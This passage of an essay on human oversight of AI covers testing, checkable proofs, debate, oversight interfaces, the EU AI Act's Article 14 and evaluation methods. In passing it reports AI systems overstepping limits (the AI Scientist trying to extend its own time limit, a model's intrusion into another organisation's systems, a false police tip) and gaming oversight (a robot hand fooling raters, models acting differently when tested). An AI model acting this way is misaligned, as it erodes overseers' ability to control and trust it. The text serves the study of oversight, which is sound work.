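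The history of heart drugs supports London's distrust of plausible mechanisms. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. In 1989, researchers reported that more patients died on two of these drugs than on a placebo.

*Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, makes a similar point with the question of whether people board planes because they understand the physics or because flying has a good safety record. But passengers can do without that understanding because engineers have it. The record is good partly because, after a crash, engineers use what they know to find out what went wrong and fix it in other aircraft.

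The usual reply to London is that tests cover only the situations somebody thought to test. The pneumonia networks scored well on past patients even though they had probably learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. London could answer that a score on past records is not a trial. If a hospital had used a network to decide whom to admit and counted the deaths, it might have found the problem. But it would have had to look at asthmatics separately, and some of them might have died first. The researchers found the problem by reading the asthma rule, without harming anyone.

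Testing also gives weak assurance about rare failures. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 tests without a failure are good evidence only that the system fails less than about once in 1,000 uses, and only if those uses resemble the tests.

A drug is easier to test than a language model for two reasons. The lithium in a patient's tablet is the same substance that was tested in the trial, whereas a developer may replace a model several times a year. A language model may also detect a safety test and behave differently during it.

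### Proofs that a computer has checked

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if a model proposed a group, a program would only have to look up

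300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs

to confirm it. How the model had found the group would make no difference.

Mathematical proofs can be checked in this way too. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas for larger tables have many more terms, but a shortcut makes the determinant quick to compute, with the number of steps staying below a fixed power of the number of rows.

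The proofs show that the permanent has no such shortcut using only additions and multiplications. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow reports the bound from Anthropic's proof. For large *n*, the number of steps is at least

2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c*(log *n*)^(1/3))

where *c* is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The power of *n* on the right keeps growing as *n* grows, so the number of steps eventually exceeds any fixed power.

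Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this certified them well beyond what a journal would normally demand. Although a computer had already confirmed that the proofs were valid, Aaronson, one of the people best placed to understand them, referred to "what little I understand so far" and could not yet explain how the arguments get around one of the known barriers to such results.

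People still have to check what a proof proves. Gasarch points out in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so the computer verifies a different theorem from the one intended. Suppose a hospital wants software that sorts patients by urgency and asks for a proof that its output is always in the right order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this requirement. To catch the mistake, someone has to read the statement being proved and notice that it doesn't require every patient to be on the list.

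Reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof. In a dialogue on Computational Complexity, Fortnow admits he has not read the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Reading it at one line a second would take 197 days without a break.

### What mathematicians still want from understanding

A person can check every step of a proof without understanding it. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours working through a difficult manuscript as a graduate student in 1985. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof instead of the details, he "had nothing".

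The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, want authors to have that intuition. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. Authors who do this probably couldn't say why the problem matters or what to study next. The 2027 conference therefore requires each paper to have a video in which an author explains it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because of a poor talk. Reviewers may use language models to help check correctness, but not to replace their own judgement.

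The organisers have practical reasons for this, including the large number of submissions and the risk that speakers can't answer basic questions. But understanding also lets people use a result. Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of it with a Lean certificate. Her first reaction, quoted in Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), was that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. Within about a month, after studying it with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, she was giving talks on its main ideas and pointing out parts that could be useful elsewhere.

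Similarly, Fortnow needed to know roughly how the VP ≠ VNP proof worked to say that it gives no technique for settling the more famous question of P versus NP. Someone can decide whether to accept a theorem without this knowledge, but needs it to decide whether the same method will work on the next problem.

### Tasks without a checker

Most of the work people give to AI has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Programmers can run tests, but these cover only some inputs. A doctor can see how a patient does on the recommended drug but not how the same patient would have done on another. People can check a forecast only after the event, and they may disagree indefinitely about whether a summary is fair or a policy is wise.

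People may not know in advance what they would count as correct. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three user studies of how people check an agent's work. Participants' criteria were subjective and changed as they went along. An interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

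Even mathematicians have trouble putting some things into a form that a computer can check. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a short proof that relies on a certain calculation being fast. The calculation's speed is so obvious that an earlier post about the proof never mentioned it, but proving it in Lean is very complicated.

Zhu, Lu and Ding argue in a 2026 paper in the journal *AI and Ethics* that a model should give reasons an expert can check against outside criteria, and that oversight doesn't require those reasons to be faithful to the model's internal reasoning. They also argue that developers should design the output so that checking it takes less work than redoing the task. For example, a model that recommends a drug might cite the guideline, the patient's weight and the relevant test result, which a doctor could look up in a minute or two.

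This would have helped the Dutch civil servants, who got no reasons. But reasons can pass the check and still leave out something important, such as the effect of the candidate's name in the hiring test by Macar and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues consider checkable reasons sufficient for meaningful oversight, but that seems true only where the outside criteria cover everything the overseer is supposed to protect.

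### Help from other models

An overseer who can't check an output alone could ask another model for help. In the simplest arrangement, that model criticises the answer. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue for different answers while a person judges who wins. They hoped a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute. If one model argues that a long contract allows early termination, the other can point to the clause that forbids it, and the judge has to read only that clause.

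Debate has helped human judges in several experiments. In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they were not allowed to read. Two models that had read the story argued for different answers and could quote from it, and software verified the quotations. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19. Judges who saw a debate were about 10% more accurate than those who had a single AI adviser, though people sceptical of mainstream views gained less.

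The effect was smaller when Palod and colleagues gave people arguments for and against exam answers. One likely reason is that participants who couldn't solve a problem had nothing like a genuine quotation to settle the matter. The story experiment gave judges such quotations, but it was artificial, because their only handicap was that the researchers had hidden the text.

The critic may be as opaque as the model it criticises. This matters little when the critic raises an objection that the overseer can check. If it flags line 40 of a program for deleting the wrong file, a programmer can look at line 40. But when the critic raises no objection, the overseer has no specific claim to check. If the critic finds 80 of 100 errors, the other 20 look just like correct work. Those 20 may also be the hardest to find by any other means, especially if the critic is a copy of the model that made them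 and misses the same kinds of error.

Longer chains of helpers make this worse. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) considers hierarchies in which a person supervises agents that supervise other agents. If each agent works to win the approval of the one above, it checks its work against a guess about what that agent will approve rather than against the task. Errors in these guesses can add up unnoticed. The paper recommends keeping records that people can retrieve and check, so the person at the top doesn't have to trust every agent in between.

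### How much an overseer has to know

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for an overseer to be effective at reducing risk. The overseer needs causal power, meaning they can change what the system does or its effects. They need epistemic access, meaning they know enough about the situation. They need self-control, which they lose if the job is too dull for anyone to concentrate on. And they need fitting intentions, since someone who is happy with a discriminatory result won't correct it.

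Epistemic access is an overseer's knowledge of what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. Sterz and colleagues say an overseer may be ignorant of some things as long as they know enough to achieve their aims. They treat explanations as one way to improve epistemic access, alongside training, subject expertise and tools that select which outputs to review.

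How much a supervisor needs to understand therefore depends on the risk, and none of the people in these examples needed to follow a neural network's arithmetic. Someone with a stop button beside a factory robot has to see that the arm is about to hit a colleague, but not why. The physicians whose heart-sound AI was getting worse needed to know its recent error rate, which an explanation of its calculation might not have told them. The Dutch reviewers needed to know that nationality added points to the score, and the scientists with the fruit flies needed to know which flies the agent had used.

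Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague so that the definition can fit different jobs. But this means an organisation can't use the definition alone to show that its overseers know enough. It has to work out what the overseers would need to notice to prevent each kind of harm, and whether they can notice it.

Sometimes a system can tell a person when it needs help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which a model gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The method guarantees that

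chance that the set contains the right answer ≥ 1 − *α*

where people choose *α* in advance, for example 5%. If the set contains one answer, the system goes ahead, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people have done better when choosing from such a set. No one has to understand the model for the guarantee to hold, but it is an average over cases like those used to set the method up. It may fail for an unusual patient, which is when a doctor would most want to rely on it.

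### Correcting for what evaluators believe

Overseers can be wrong about what a system did as well as why. Developers often train models on people's ratings, so these mistakes can affect later behaviour. In an early example, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball sometimes hovered between the ball and the camera instead. Evaluators watching the video gave it good ratings because they thought it had grasped the ball.

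Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose correcting for such mistakes by modelling what the evaluator believes. They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Let *λ*ᵢ be the extent to which feature *i* is really present, *ε*ᵢ the extent to which the evaluator believes it is present, and *r*ᵢ how much the evaluator values it. Then

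true value = *λ*₁*r*₁ + *λ*₂*r*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*r*ₙ

rating = *ε*₁*r*₁ + *ε*₂*r*₂ + … + *ε*ₙ*r*ₙ

Suppose grasping is the only feature and the evaluator gives the hovering hand 10 points. Ordinary training would assign hovering a value of 10. But if the developer knows the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball (*ε* = 1), the developer can infer from the rating that grasping is worth 10. The hand didn't grasp anything (*λ* = 0), so hovering is worth nothing.

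With more features, one rating may not be enough to show how much each is worth. If the evaluator believes the hand grasped the ball gently, the 10 points could be for the grasp, for the gentleness or for both. If the evaluator then gives 6 points to a second video, which they see as a rough grasp, the grasp is worth 6 points and the gentleness 4. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the available observations can be combined to cover every set of features that can occur.

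The method makes understanding the evaluator part of supervising the AI. This is appealing when the AI is too complex for the evaluator to follow, but so far it is only a theory. Developers don't have a list of the features people care about, let alone a precise account of what those people believe. Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model to represent these beliefs, which would make supervision depend on another opaque model. Someone or something also has to know what the hand really did. And the method corrects ratings for use in training, so it wouldn't help an overseer who has to decide now whether to stop an agent.

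### When checking the result is enough

An overseer can rely on checking only the result if the check covers everything that matters, works for the case at hand without depending on the system's own claims, and happens before the system can do irreversible harm. Otherwise, the overseer needs to see enough of the process to make up for what the check misses.

Timing is often the problem when people supervise agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says that a person in the loop is not a meaningful control if they get the wrong evidence or step in after the change that matters. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly says that reviewing an agent's emails to outsiders, money transfers and changes to live databases afterwards is not enough if their effects are irreversible and leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

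| Task | What checking the result can miss | What else the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Whether the formal statement means what people intended | The statement and its definitions |
| Analysing new laboratory data | A wrong method, since nobody knows the right number | The data used and the steps taken |
| Choosing whom to interview | Discrimination, since each decision may look reasonable | The decisions on the same CVs under other names |
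| Deleting files on a shared server | Nothing, but the check comes too late | The exact command before it runs |
| Working unsupervised after passing safety tests | Behaviour that the model shows only outside tests | Monitoring in real use, and evidence from inside the model |

For most of these tasks, a person with the right skills could read what they need without knowing anything about the model's weights. Only the last might require tools that look inside the model, because a model that recognises that it is being tested can produce good results and an innocent-looking record of how it got them.

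## What to show an overseer, and which controls to give

To supervise most tasks, an overseer needs a few facts, such as which files an agent used or which command it is about to run. The oversight interface has to get those facts to the overseer in time and give them a way to act. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues that something may be wrong until they have enough evidence to intervene. Each cue has to be on the screen, and the overseer has to notice and understand it. A complete log shows many cues but makes most of them hard to notice.

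### Choosing a few useful cues

Passi and Singh complain that designers tend to show whatever a system can easily produce. For example, a scrolling log of an agent's exchanges with its tools is easy to add, but it does little to help users notice that the agent has retained a false claim from one of those exchanges. They recommend "actionable transparency", which means showing the cues that let people recognise a failure while they can still do something about it.

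Ryo, the lead researcher in the fruit-fly laboratory, uses a simple cue of this kind when an agent labels whether a fly's leg is on the ground or swinging. He looks at a plot of how far forward the tips of the two front legs are over about two seconds. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so one line should be near its top when the other is near its bottom. If the lines rise and fall together, something went wrong before the labelling began; perhaps the agent read the same leg twice. Ryo can see this at a glance, without reading the agent's code.

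Another plot shows a leg's speed, with a dotted line at 20 millimetres a second. Below that speed the leg counts as on the ground, and above it as swinging. A trained classifier might do better, since it could also use the fly's posture and what happens just before and after. Ryo would accept a classifier, but the cutoff lets him see the rule and the signal together and judge whether the rule makes sense.

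Neither plot reveals the one-frame shift that can occur when an agent moves data between Python and MATLAB. Suppose the left leg's position at frame *t* is sin(*ωt*) and the right leg's is −sin(*ωt*), so the two always add up to zero. If both move one frame later, they become

sin(*ω*(*t* − 1)) and −sin(*ω*(*t* − 1))

and still add up to zero. The plot compares the legs with each other, so it can't reveal an error that affects both equally.

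How much the shift matters depends on what the scientists want to know. If a leg spends ten frames on the ground and then five in the air, moving every label by one frame makes 2 labels in every 15 wrong. The average length of a step would still be correct, but the time of every landing would be off by one frame.

To catch the shift, a designer could add another cue that marks a known frame, such as the first frame of a walk, in both files and shows whether the marks still line up after the agent has processed them. But the designer would have to think of the indexing mistake first. A short list of cues can't cover failures nobody anticipated, so the overseer still needs access to the full record. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. They also think that what the interface shows should depend on the user, since an expert with a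 high-stakes task may need every tool call, while a novice may do better with alerts and a summary.

Passi and Singh observed how one laboratory worked but did not measure how many errors people caught with such plots. Some caution is reasonable, because the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people more confident but not noticeably more accurate.

### Laying out the reasoning

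The layout of an argument can matter to an overseer checking it, even if the content stays the same. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of showing a model's solution to a school mathematics problem. The solution appeared as ordinary text, as text shown one step at a time, as simplified program code with one line per step, or as a graph with a box for each quantity and arrows for the operations between them.

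In one problem, a bathroom is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, each tile measures 6 inches, and the model has to find the floor area in square feet. In the graph, the boxes for "10 tiles" and "6 inches" lead to "60 inches", which leads to "5 feet". If the model had turned 60 inches into 6 feet, a reader could find the mistake by checking the one arrow between those two boxes.

The 125 participants were undergraduates at two American universities. Each saw only one kind of display and checked ten solutions of four to seven steps. Nine of the ten contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a missing step or an invented number. Participants had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

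| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in separate steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program-like code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People with any of the three interactive displays did significantly better than people with plain text, both at judging solutions and at finding the faulty step. The differences in time between displays could easily be chance, and so could the differences in accuracy among the three interactive ones. (The paper prints exactly the same overall test result for accuracy, step-finding and time, which is probably a mistake, but its comparisons between pairs of displays do not depend on that figure.)

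The graph may therefore account for little of the benefit. Unlike the plain text, all three interactive displays also had a side panel with the problem and a summary of its numbers, and they gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. Zhou and colleagues did not test these features separately, so a designer might get much of the benefit by adding only the summary and the colours.

Because nine of the ten solutions were wrong, anyone who rejected all of them would have scored 90%, which is better than the average in any group. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people could tell good solutions from bad ones. Finding the faulty step is stronger evidence, because nobody can do that just by being suspicious. But real overseers see far fewer errors, and may look less carefully when they expect the answer to be right.

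The solutions were also very short. A graph of five steps fits on a screen, but one of several hundred could be as tiring to read as the text it replaces. Plain text doesn't always hinder people either. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, they found nearly all the errors planted in it.

Zhou and colleagues produced their structured display by having a language model label the parts of each solution and fit them into a fixed template. In everyday use, the model that draws the graph might leave out a step or correct a mistake without flagging it, so the overseer would be checking a tidied version of the reasoning. Even an accurate graph helps people check only the argument, which may not be how the supervised model reached its answer.

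### Adding friction where it helps

A display can't help an overseer who has stopped looking at it. Mitchell and colleagues list ways to make overseers think at important moments and to spare their attention the rest of the time. They drew the list from earlier research and ran no tests, so some measures are much better supported than others.

| Measure | How it works | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own view first | The overseer writes down an answer before seeing the AI's | Tested on single answers: Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing people to think first reduced overreliance |
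| Choosing when to see the advice | The overseer can work alone and ask for the AI's answer later | Tested in the same experiment, again on single answers |
| Questions at important moments | The interface asks, for example, what evidence would change the overseer's mind | Tested in a similar form on AI-written plans, where a question about assumptions reduced overreliance |
| Automatic checks | Software checks whatever needs no human judgement | Tested by Anthropic, whose check blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands |
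| Approval only for consequential actions | The agent does routine work alone and stops before, say, a payment | Proposed |
| Review in batches | The agent finishes a unit of work and then shows all the changes together | Proposed |
| Breaks and rotation | Overseers stop after a set time or switch to other tasks | Proposed for people who oversee agents |

Overseers who record their own view first have to do the task themselves, which removes much of the reason for using an AI. For an agent that runs for hours, the overseer could instead write down a few expectations, such as "the average should include all five flies", and compare them with what the agent did. That would take a minute, but nobody seems to have tested whether it works.

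Limiting approvals to consequential actions is meant to reduce approval fatigue. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, ten of which could do serious damage, and the overseer can spend 1,000 seconds on approvals. If the agent asks about every action, each request gets five seconds. If it asks only about the dangerous ten, each gets 100 seconds, enough to look up the files a command would delete. Mitchell and colleagues add that the interface could offer several actions to choose from instead of one to accept or reject.

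Requiring approval only for certain actions depends on someone having sorted the actions correctly beforehand. If Anthropic had used its list of prohibited actions to decide when its model must ask for approval, the false tip to the Philadelphia police would still have gone through, because the list did not mention submitting forms.

Requests for approval also don't help when a series of harmless steps leads to a wrong result. The agent that used one fly to represent the whole group took no step that anyone would have thought to require approval for. Batch review suits such errors better because the overseer sees related steps together and might notice that four of the five flies never appear in the calculation. But if the agent makes a wrong assumption early, everything later in the batch may depend on it. The batch also has to be reversible, so this kind of review works when an agent rewrites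 copies of 20 files but not when it sends 20 emails.

### Stopping, undoing and setting limits

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh use this as an example of how companies present the user as the safeguard. Users can stop the agent, but they first have to notice that it is doing something wrong.

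Suppose an agent is deleting the wrong folder of 60 files, one file a second. An overseer reading a scrolling log might need 40 seconds to work out what is happening, and by then 40 files are gone. If the screen shows the folder's name and the number of files, the same person might stop the agent after five seconds, with five files lost. The stop button is the same in both cases, but the second screen makes the mistake easier to see.

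Some agents pause so that the user can approve intermediate results, but by then the user may have lost track of how the agent got there. Passi and Singh therefore want builders to condense the record of the agent's work into a few cues that help the user catch up and that relate to something the user can do next.

Stopping an agent can do harm. If it has taken money out of one account but not yet paid it into another, stopping it leaves the transfer half finished. Designers have to decide in advance where the agent can safely stop, and a stop button may have to take effect only at the next such point.

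An undo function gives the overseer more time, since they can reverse a mistake after it happens. It works well for an agent's changes to files if the system keeps earlier versions, but not for a message that somebody has already read. It is also no use until somebody notices the mistake. Anthropic discovered one of its model's intrusions into another organisation's systems only seven months after it happened.

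Limits set beforehand still work when nobody is watching. The user or their employer can restrict which folders and outside services an agent can reach, how much computing time it uses and how many tool calls it makes. If an agent has no access to the shared server, it can't delete a colleague's work there, however it interprets the instruction "clean up old branches".

A limit holds only if the agent can't change it. The AI Scientist could try to extend its own time limit because the limit was in code it could edit. If the operating system had enforced the limit, it would have been harder to get around.

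Setting limits well also requires users to guess what might go wrong, find the right setting and understand its effects, so Passi and Singh ask builders to explain what each setting does and when to use it. If a strict limit keeps blocking an agent from something it needs, the user may remove the limit, as many users of Claude Code have done with its permission checks. Passi and Singh did not compare these controls in an experiment, so the case for them rests on how they work and on examples of what happened without them.

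### What is left for the person to do

An overseer who used to do the task may keep doing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports this from four workshops with 12 people who had graded students' work in psychology or computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each.

Most participants began by grading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and often frustrating. One blamed the layout, which looked like a familiar exam and led them back into old habits. On reflection, the groups preferred to check only some answers, such as those with zero or full marks, unusual ones, or those that would make a student fail. Some also suggested checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which might keep people going but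 would not necessarily lead them to the errors.

In a second session, the groups drew paper designs for a better interface. Two groups left out buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer, so that people would not feel they had to grade every one. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. All four groups wanted ways to sort or group the answers, and one participant wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about.

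Sorting strongly affects which answers get checked. An overseer who spends a minute on each answer has time to check 20 of the 82. If the interface puts the least confident grades at the top, any grade that is both confident and wrong is likely to be among the 62 that nobody opens. A designer could include a few randomly chosen answers to catch some of these. Removing the accept button also has a drawback, because the record no longer shows which answers a person has looked at.

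People's feelings about the work may also influence which errors they correct. One participant felt bad checking answers with full marks, because the only possible correction was to take marks away. Another found it more satisfying to look for students whom the AI had graded too harshly. If overseers follow such preferences, they will correct harsh grades more often than generous ones.

The participants also wanted company. One group proposed a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other graders, and another wanted a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may help overseers feel connected to it but also bias their judgement. They combined the workshop findings with a psychological model of good work into 12 points for designers to consider, including a variety of skills, a clear role, freedom to decide when and how to check,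 and a manageable workload.

The workshops involved 12 participants and designs on paper, and Faas and colleagues did not measure whether any of the designs would help people catch more errors. The results are therefore better evidence of how overseers experience the job than of how to make them good at it. But frustration and boredom matter in a job that depends on sustained attention, and an interface that leads people to redo all the work is a poor basis for supervision.

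### Dividing oversight between people

Some failures are nearly impossible to see in a single case, so no display could help one overseer catch them. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in the AI's report on one patient. In the systemic layer, developers or safety officers look for patterns across many patients, and may retrain the system or change how people use it. In the compliance layer, a hospital's compliance officer, for example, enforces legal and contractual duties, such as by requiring the developer to retrain the model.

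Suppose an AI tool that used to miss 5% of bleeds on head scans now misses 10%. A radiologist who sees 20 bleeds a month would see misses rise, on average, from one to two, which could easily be bad luck. A group of hospitals with 1,000 bleeds a month would see misses rise from about 50 to about 100, and chance alone would rarely add more than about 15. The group's safety officer could notice the decline without looking at any scans, as long as someone later found and recorded the missed bleeds.

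The layers also differ in what people can do about a problem. The radiologist can override one result but probably can't switch the tool off for the whole hospital. In the example from Gaube and colleagues, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead can suspend its use for some conditions and report the fault to the vendor. The interface therefore must let the radiologist report a suspicion, and somebody has to be responsible for reading the report.

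More layers of oversight can also lead everyone to rely on someone else. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other. This suggests that the template helps organisations find gaps on paper, but it does not show that organisations with three layers suffer less harm than those with one.

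An organisation also has to protect its overseers' attention and skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly practise the task without AI, and that nobody approve work if they benefit from its approval. They think better displays and records would solve part of the problem, but a better display won't refresh someone at the end of a long session or give an overseer expertise they never had.

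Passi and Singh also recommend that organisations decide in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its access or demand that it repeat the work, and that they secure the right to see its records before adopting it. They warn that users without such powers may become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

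European law will make some of these design choices compulsory. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation using it to implement.

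The system must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state

A stop button would therefore cover only part of the last requirement. The article requires that the overseer be able to interpret the output, with the help of whatever tools and methods are available, but not that they be able to follow the model's calculation.

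Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras against a list of suspects. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, although the law allows exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. If each person would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 4%. But the benefit is probably smaller, because two people comparing the same similar faces are likely to make the same mistake.

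These duties do not apply yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products that other EU laws already regulate. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, citing late technical standards as one reason.

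The standards are meant to give companies a recognised way to show that they comply. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. When the Parliament's research service updated the timeline in October 2026, the bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The July amendments also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", but now they only have to take measures to support it. A separate article of the Act still requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

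In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they assume people can provide this oversight, although the evidence suggests they cannot. Such a policy can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. Green would require government agencies to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

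Later experiments support much of this. Most of the physicians whose heart-sound AI got worse did not volunteer that anything had changed, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. But performance also depends on the design. Students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment found many more faulty steps with a better display, so these failures don't show that people cannot oversee AI at all. Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable, because an organisation can't tell from a rule or a job description how many errors its overseers will catch.

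Article 14 is open to this objection. A company might treat it as a checklist and supply a manual, a warning about overreliance and a stop button. But the article requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", which suggests that a product with all three would still fall short if its overseers could not catch its serious errors. Until the remaining standards appear, companies and regulators have no agreed way to tell whether overseers can catch those errors.

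## How to test whether an interface supports supervision

The only sure way to find out whether overseers catch a system's serious errors is to show them some and count how many they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation, meant for explanations, suit oversight interfaces just as well. Suppose an agent tidies an office's shared folders and asks for approval before deleting anything. A new approval screen shows the folder, the number of files and the agent's reason.

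The most realistic level is application-grounded evaluation, in which real people do real tasks. The office staff would use the new screen for a few weeks, and researchers would compare the number of files lost by mistake with the number lost using the old screen. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest measuring how well people do when another person writes the explanation, as a baseline. If a colleague's note prevents far more mistakes than the agent's stated reason does, the screen could be much better.

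Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplified tasks. Volunteers might judge requests about invented folders, which is cheaper and lets researchers control things like time pressure. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three exercises:

- In a forced choice, people pick the better of two explanations.
- In forward simulation, they predict the system's output from the input and the explanation. Here they would say which files the agent is about to delete.
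- In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to get a different one, such as which words in the instruction would make the agent keep last year's invoices.

A forced choice measures preference, and the two simulation exercises test understanding. But someone who correctly predicts that the agent will delete the invoices may still approve the request. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw the weights of the simplest model predicted its outputs best, yet seeing a model's weights made people worse at correcting its mistakes. A test of supervision must therefore also measure whether people would let the agent go ahead.

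Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure in place of people. A program could run each command on a copy of the folder and check that the screen lists every file that disappears. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of such measures, cites their objectivity and savings in time and money as advantages. But a screen could pass the file test by listing 4,000 names that nobody will read. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider these measures most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, though the measures may also suit immature methods or cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

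### Why ratings are not enough

Asking users whether they trust an interface and find it clear, as many developers would do first, may reveal little about whether it supports supervision. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl et al., 2026) reports that physicians' average trust rating in the heart-sound experiment fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 while the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero. Half of the physicians classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy held steady, but their confidence in their own judgement fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

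High confidence can also be misleading. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained silent defects, which passed the automatic checks. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect that was in front of them. They readily noticed that something was wrong when a defect made the checks fail visibly.

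A developer who chooses an interface by its ratings could reject the safer design. People who checked AI-written plans did not prefer the prompt that reduced overreliance most. Ratings and performance do sometimes agree. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, students found errors best with the graph and also felt they understood the solution best with it. Developers can also use ratings to learn whether people will tolerate an interface.

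Four other measures say more about supervision: the share of wrong outputs that people catch, the share of right outputs that they reject, the time they take, and the harm they prevent by intervening. The last is closest to what Gaube and colleagues mean by effective oversight. Roughly,

harm prevented = errors × share caught × share stopped in time × average harm per error

minus any harm that needless interventions cause. Suppose one interface helps people catch 85.6% of 50 errors, but its stop button works in time for only half of them. It prevents about 21 harmful outcomes. Another, with which people catch only 73.5% but stop 90% of those in time, prevents about 33.

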